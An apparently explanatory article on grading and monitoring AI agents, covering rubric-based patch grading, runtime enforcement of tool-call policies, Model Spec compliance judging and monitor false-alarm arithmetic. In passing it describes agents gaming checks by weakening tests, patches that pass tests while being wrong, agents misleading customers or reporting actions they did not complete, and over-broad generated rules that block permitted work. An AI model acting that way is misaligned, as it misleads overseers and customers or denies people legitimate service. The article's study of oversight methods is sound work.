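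Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if a prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should fix both. This is close to what OpenAI criticized as tests that are too wide, since both check for something the instructions don't mention. The difference is whether a competent programmer could infer the requirement. Someone fixing a bug might well look for copies of it, but nobody could infer from a missing zero that `nthroot_mod` had two other open issues. Many cases will be less clear, and the task's author will have to decide what counts as obvious.

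| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has since scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Cognition's own model lost more than half its score on the new version of the benchmark, so the company has at least not tuned it to favor its product.

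Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%. Patches that fail a blocking criterion score zero and the others score at most 100%, so at least 45.5% of its patches must have met every blocking criterion. The score doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches. The drop from the older version doesn't show how much harder the grading became, because the tasks changed too.

### Having an agent write the criteria

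Spending forty hours of a maintainer's time on each task is practical for a benchmark but not for a training set with thousands of tasks. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the criteria instead, for about 25 cents per problem. The model explores the project's code and writes about 20 criteria with weights from 1 to 3. They cover whether the patch changes the right places, meets the request, avoids cheating (such as weakening existing tests) and should run correctly. GPT-5 then reads each patch and marks every criterion as met or unmet, without running any code.

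To test the rubrics, the researchers had two small models write 16 patches for each problem in SWE-bench Verified and picked the patch with the highest rubric score. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed SWE-bench's hidden tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
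| A model's overall judgment of each patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written by an agent | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| The hidden tests themselves (the upper limit) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubrics did best for both models. When Sonnet wrote them from the issue alone, without exploring the code, the results fell by 4.0 and 1.4 points. But this comparison treats SWE-bench's tests as the truth, so a rubric that catches a fault the tests miss gets no credit for it.

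Raghavendra and colleagues therefore looked at patches that passed the tests but got a low rubric score. In one problem, the charting library Matplotlib crashed when a user placed a small chart inside a larger one and saved the figure with tight margins. It crashed because an object it needed to calculate the small chart's size was missing. One patch returned a size of zero whenever the object was missing. This stopped the crash and passed the tests, but Matplotlib now ignored the small chart when setting the margins, so the saved figure no longer placed it correctly. The rubric required the small chart to keep its position and size, which the tests did not check.

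In a sample of 100 problems, GPT-5 rated 54% of the failed criteria on such patches as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. It rated the other 46% as unhelpful, for instance because they repeated another criterion or required one particular fix. These ratings are weaker evidence than a maintainer's review, especially since GPT-5 had also graded the patches.

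Some of the generated criteria are too narrow, like some of SWE-bench's tests. One for a Django problem requires the patch to stay between lines 1218 and 1230 of a certain file, although a correct fix could easily be elsewhere. The human-written fixes that the projects accepted averaged only 0.82 out of 1 on Sonnet's rubrics, losing points most consistently on criteria about where to make the change.

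## Which rules can be checked while a system is in use?

An AI agent that takes payments or changes bookings does so by calling tools, which are programs that carry out these operations. Each call takes effect immediately, whereas a maintainer can read a code patch before merging it. Companies give these agents a written conduct policy, and to enforce it, someone has to turn it into checks that run on the working system, either before each tool call or on the record afterwards.

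### Rules about actions and rules about meaning

Suppose an agent on a billing line may not use any account tool before it has verified the caller. The system logs every tool call and its result, so a program can check this rule without interpreting the conversation. The rule is a condition on the order of events:

for every call to an account tool at step *i*, a verification call succeeded at some step *j* < *i*

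The rule "Do not mislead the customer" cannot be written as an executable check, because an agent can mislead someone with a true sentence. For example, it might say "Your bill balance is zero" when the customer has missed an instalment on a payment plan. The grader has to work out what the customer would conclude.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules about sequences of tool calls in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order. One of their examples is

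G(search → F cite)

G means "at every point" and F means "at some later point", so the citation rule requires the agent to eventually follow every search with a citation. A program can detect a breach of the verification rule the moment the agent tries to open an account. It can't detect a breach of the citation rule until the run ends, because the agent could still add the citation. The system therefore blocks calls that definitely violate a rule and checks the citation rule after the run ends.

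A weighted sum of the same rules can serve as a training reward. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small Qwen model this way with GRPO, and its accuracy on their benchmark rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. But half of the reward came from correct answers and similarity to a reference solution, and the tasks were artificial arithmetic procedures.

Some rules about meaning can be partly checked against the log. To approximate "make no unsupported claims", Elkoussy and Perez required every file path, identifier and number in an answer to appear in an earlier tool result. In a test on software questions, 20.9% of answers passed, but a model that read the whole record judged only 6.4% fully supported. A refusal passes automatically because it contains nothing to look up, and an answer that makes a false claim about a real file can also pass.

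### Code and model graders on the same calls

*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of grader on simulated calls to a utility company. The voice agent must verify the caller, quote a payment plan before creating it, and confirm an email address before switching the customer to paperless bills.

The code grader used pattern matching and a parser for spoken numbers. The model grader received explicit checks that specified the value to look for, the allowed tolerance and the relevant part of the call. On 744 checks from 97 calls, two versions of GPT-5.6 agreed with the code grader 99.1% and 98.9% of the time. The table gives some results for the version that agreed more often.

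| Check | Evidence | Agreement with code |
|---|---|---|
| No account tool before verification | Tool calls | 97 of 97 |
| Forbidden tool not called | Tool calls | 34 of 34 |
| Plan quoted, caller responds, plan created | Tool calls and turns in the conversation | 32 of 34 |
| No secret spoken before verification | Speech | 95 of 97 |
| Figure stated on the right topic | Speech | 223 of 224 |

Agreement between two fallible graders doesn't prove that either is right. Meyer and colleagues reviewed the 15 disagreements and found that the models were right in seven and the code in eight. All the code's errors came from misreading speech, such as getting spoken postal codes wrong or confusing the number of instalments with the length of a plan. The models' errors came from overlooking evidence or giving verdicts that contradicted the evidence they quoted.

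When a model judged broader assertions written in free prose, its verdict on the whole call matched the code's in 76 of 88 calls, compared with 85 of 88 for the explicit checks. The researchers also changed how they presented the evidence, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Even the prose assertions concerned definite facts, such as amounts and confirmations, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of how well a model would judge whether an agent misled someone.

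Checks on the order of events also need an accurate log. In a later audit, Meyer and colleagues found that some tool results were missing and others had timestamps earlier than the calls that produced them. Such errors can make correct behaviour look like a violation.

Still, the log contains information that the customer lacks. A caller who hears "your payment is recorded" can't see whether the agent recorded it. Simulated callers declared 2,072 calls successful, but 54.2% of those failed the checks.

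### Compiling a policy into enforced rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for rules that intervene while an agent works. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, the system asks the user to confirm before a bank transfer if the recipient isn't a family member. The system can also stop the agent, take a different action or have the model reconsider.

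With handwritten rules, a household-robot agent completed none of the hazardous tasks in a test set, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers then had OpenAI's o1 write the rules from short guidelines and examples. These rules stopped 95.56% of the hazardous robot tasks and 87.26% of the risky code, and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

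Wang and colleagues call the 95.56% "precision", but it is the share of hazardous cases stopped, which is normally called recall. They also report a "recall" of 70.96% after adding safe tasks. It isn't clear what this second figure measures, because they discuss both missed hazards and needless blocks.

The individual errors show that the model interpreted a vague guideline too broadly and generalized too little from examples. It turned "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its rule about what not to heat on a stove missed a kettle filled with wine, and its rule against deleting sensitive files covered only the files named in the examples.

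*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) starts from longer documents, such as regulations and company handbooks. GPT-4o extracts the rules and writes them in temporal logic, then rewords vague rules, splits compound ones and merges duplicates. When an agent proposes an action, the system retrieves the relevant rules and uses models and other tools to decide whether each condition holds. It combines the results using learned weights, so a single doubtful rule doesn't necessarily block the action. Although the rules are written in formal logic, checking them often still depends on a model's judgment of the facts.

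On a benchmark of safe and unsafe web-agent runs, the system identified 90.1% of the violated rules and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe runs. In live use, it raised the share of successful tasks that complied with policy from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab, a code management site, and from 67.9% to 80.5% on a map site, but many violations remained.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) studied what goes wrong when a program enforces extracted rules literally. In their system, a model matches each sentence of a policy to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools it should restrict. A program then enforces the rules without calling a model. It takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the user agreed.

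In an airline policy, 37% of the candidate rules couldn't work as written, compared with 13% in a retail policy. The model turned an instruction to authenticate the user first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the tools that authenticate the user. Other rules required the user's approval just to look up a flight. A program can find such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs.

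A workable rule can still have the wrong meaning. A telecom policy said to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on sending a request while a bill is overdue, which is when the company should send one. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rules on recorded runs. The ban would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. Replay is good at exposing needless blocks but less useful for finding a rule that allows too much, because a rule that rarely blocks anything looks harmless.

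The finished rules reduced violations from 66.3% to 2.6% of the calls that changed an airline booking or other record, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The 66.3% depends on interpreting the rules to require a separate confirmation from the user for every change. If one confirmation can cover a batch of changes, the figure is 36.8%.

Yu and colleagues leave out rules about what an agent may say, but other systems treat them differently. *Sapien* (2026) describes policies as patterns of allowed tool calls and sends questions of meaning to a model. *VIGIL* (2026) instructs the model that compiles a policy to mark a rule "Unsupported" if it can't connect the rule to recorded events, so the policy's owner can at least see what the system isn't checking.

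Rules can also require actions. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of a car assistant that must close any window open more than 20% when it turns on the air conditioning. If the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the program requires the assistant to close the first two.

### Behaviour documents

AI laboratories publish documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Whether a response follows many of these rules depends on what the response means, so researchers have models read the document and judge whether the response complies.

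In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models judge 5,000 responses by OpenAI's models against the Model Spec. The responses answered requests designed to bring two values into conflict. In one, a user wanted a paragraph with no caveats promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would halve its IT costs.

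Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5% and o3 flagged 35.5%. Pairs of graders agreed on between 67.5% and 76.8% of the responses. At those flag rates, pairs would agree on about 52% by chance. Kappa across all three graders was 0.42.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different readings of the text, not to oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response listed other topics. o3 passed the response because it contained no false statements. Claude failed it on the grounds that leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. The document requires accuracy, but the graders disagreed about whether an omission can violate that requirement.

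Such a disagreement can show the document's writers which passage needs a definition or an example. But graders also differ in strictness, and the requests were designed to be unusually difficult, so disagreement doesn't prove that the passage is ambiguous. A better test would be to clarify the passage and have the same graders judge the same responses again.

Some rules conflict, so clearer wording wouldn't resolve every problem. All five OpenAI models failed the check in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where the models' responses differed widely. In some of these, helping the user violated a safety rule, while refusing violated the rule to assume good intentions.

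*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on each company's own rules, with a model from the same company as the grader. On average, 81.6% of responses complied for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The figures can't be used to rank the companies, because the rules and prompts differed. The researchers also chose prompts that would produce a range of good and bad responses, so the figures don't show how often the models comply in everyday use.

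A low score can come from a badly worded rule. OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm told models to give generic safety advice "without detailing what the advice should be used for". Graders therefore failed responses that explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save someone's life. Getting more graders to agree on this reading wouldn't have helped, because the fault was in the rule's wording. A rule that refusals should normally be one sentence long was much easier to judge.

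### False alarms, misses and base rates

In monitoring, a false alarm occurs when a check flags behaviour that complies, and a miss occurs when it passes behaviour that doesn't. In the terms used for rewards, a false alarm is a false negative and a miss is a false positive. The acceptable number of each depends partly on how common violations are.

Suppose a company handles 100,000 calls a day, and its monitor flags 90% of the calls with a violation and 4.8% of the calls without one. These rates are close to those that Chen and colleagues report, although their 90.1% refers to violated rules rather than whole runs. In the main test by Meyer and colleagues, agents broke the rule on verification in about 1% of calls, the rate in the middle row of the table.

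| Calls with a violation | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 2,400 | 95% |
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 4,752 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 4,795 | 2% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. A benchmark with as many unsafe runs as safe ones corresponds to the first row, so a monitor can do well on it and still raise many false alarms in use. At a violation rate of 1%, spending five minutes on each alarm would take staff 471 hours a day. If the monitor flagged only 0.1% of compliant calls, there would be 99 false alarms and 90% of all alarms would be real. A program that checks the order of tool calls could plausibly achieve that false alarm rate if the log is accurate. Graders that disagree on a quarter of cases can't all be that accurate.

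In training, random errors at the original monitor's rates would mostly just slow learning. Errors that the policy can learn to cause are more dangerous.

In use, the verdicts don't normally update the model, but each error affects a real customer. A false alarm holds up a legitimate request, while a miss may expose someone's account. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, blocking the action is worthwhile when

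*p* × harm of the violation > (1 − *p*) × harm of a needless block

At a violation rate of 1%, *p* is 0.16. If exposing an account does 100 times as much harm as delaying a customer, blocking is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 0.01, so the system should block the action even though five out of six alarms are false. If a violation does only twice as much harm as a delay, *p* has to exceed 0.33, so the system should let the action through or ask a person.

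The response to an alarm also affects how much harm an error does. When Elkoussy and Perez blocked a call with a warning but let the agent repeat it, compliance improved for five of seven models. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule made three of the seven less compliant than with no enforcement, because they couldn't recover from their mistakes. Stopping can also do damage, for instance if an agent has cancelled a customer's old booking but not yet made the new one.

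A second check on the flagged calls can remove many false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 810 of the 900 real alarms and only 228 of the 4,752 false ones, so 78% of the remaining alarms would be real. However, two models that interpret an ambiguous rule the same way will often make the same mistake, and the second check would then remove far fewer false alarms.
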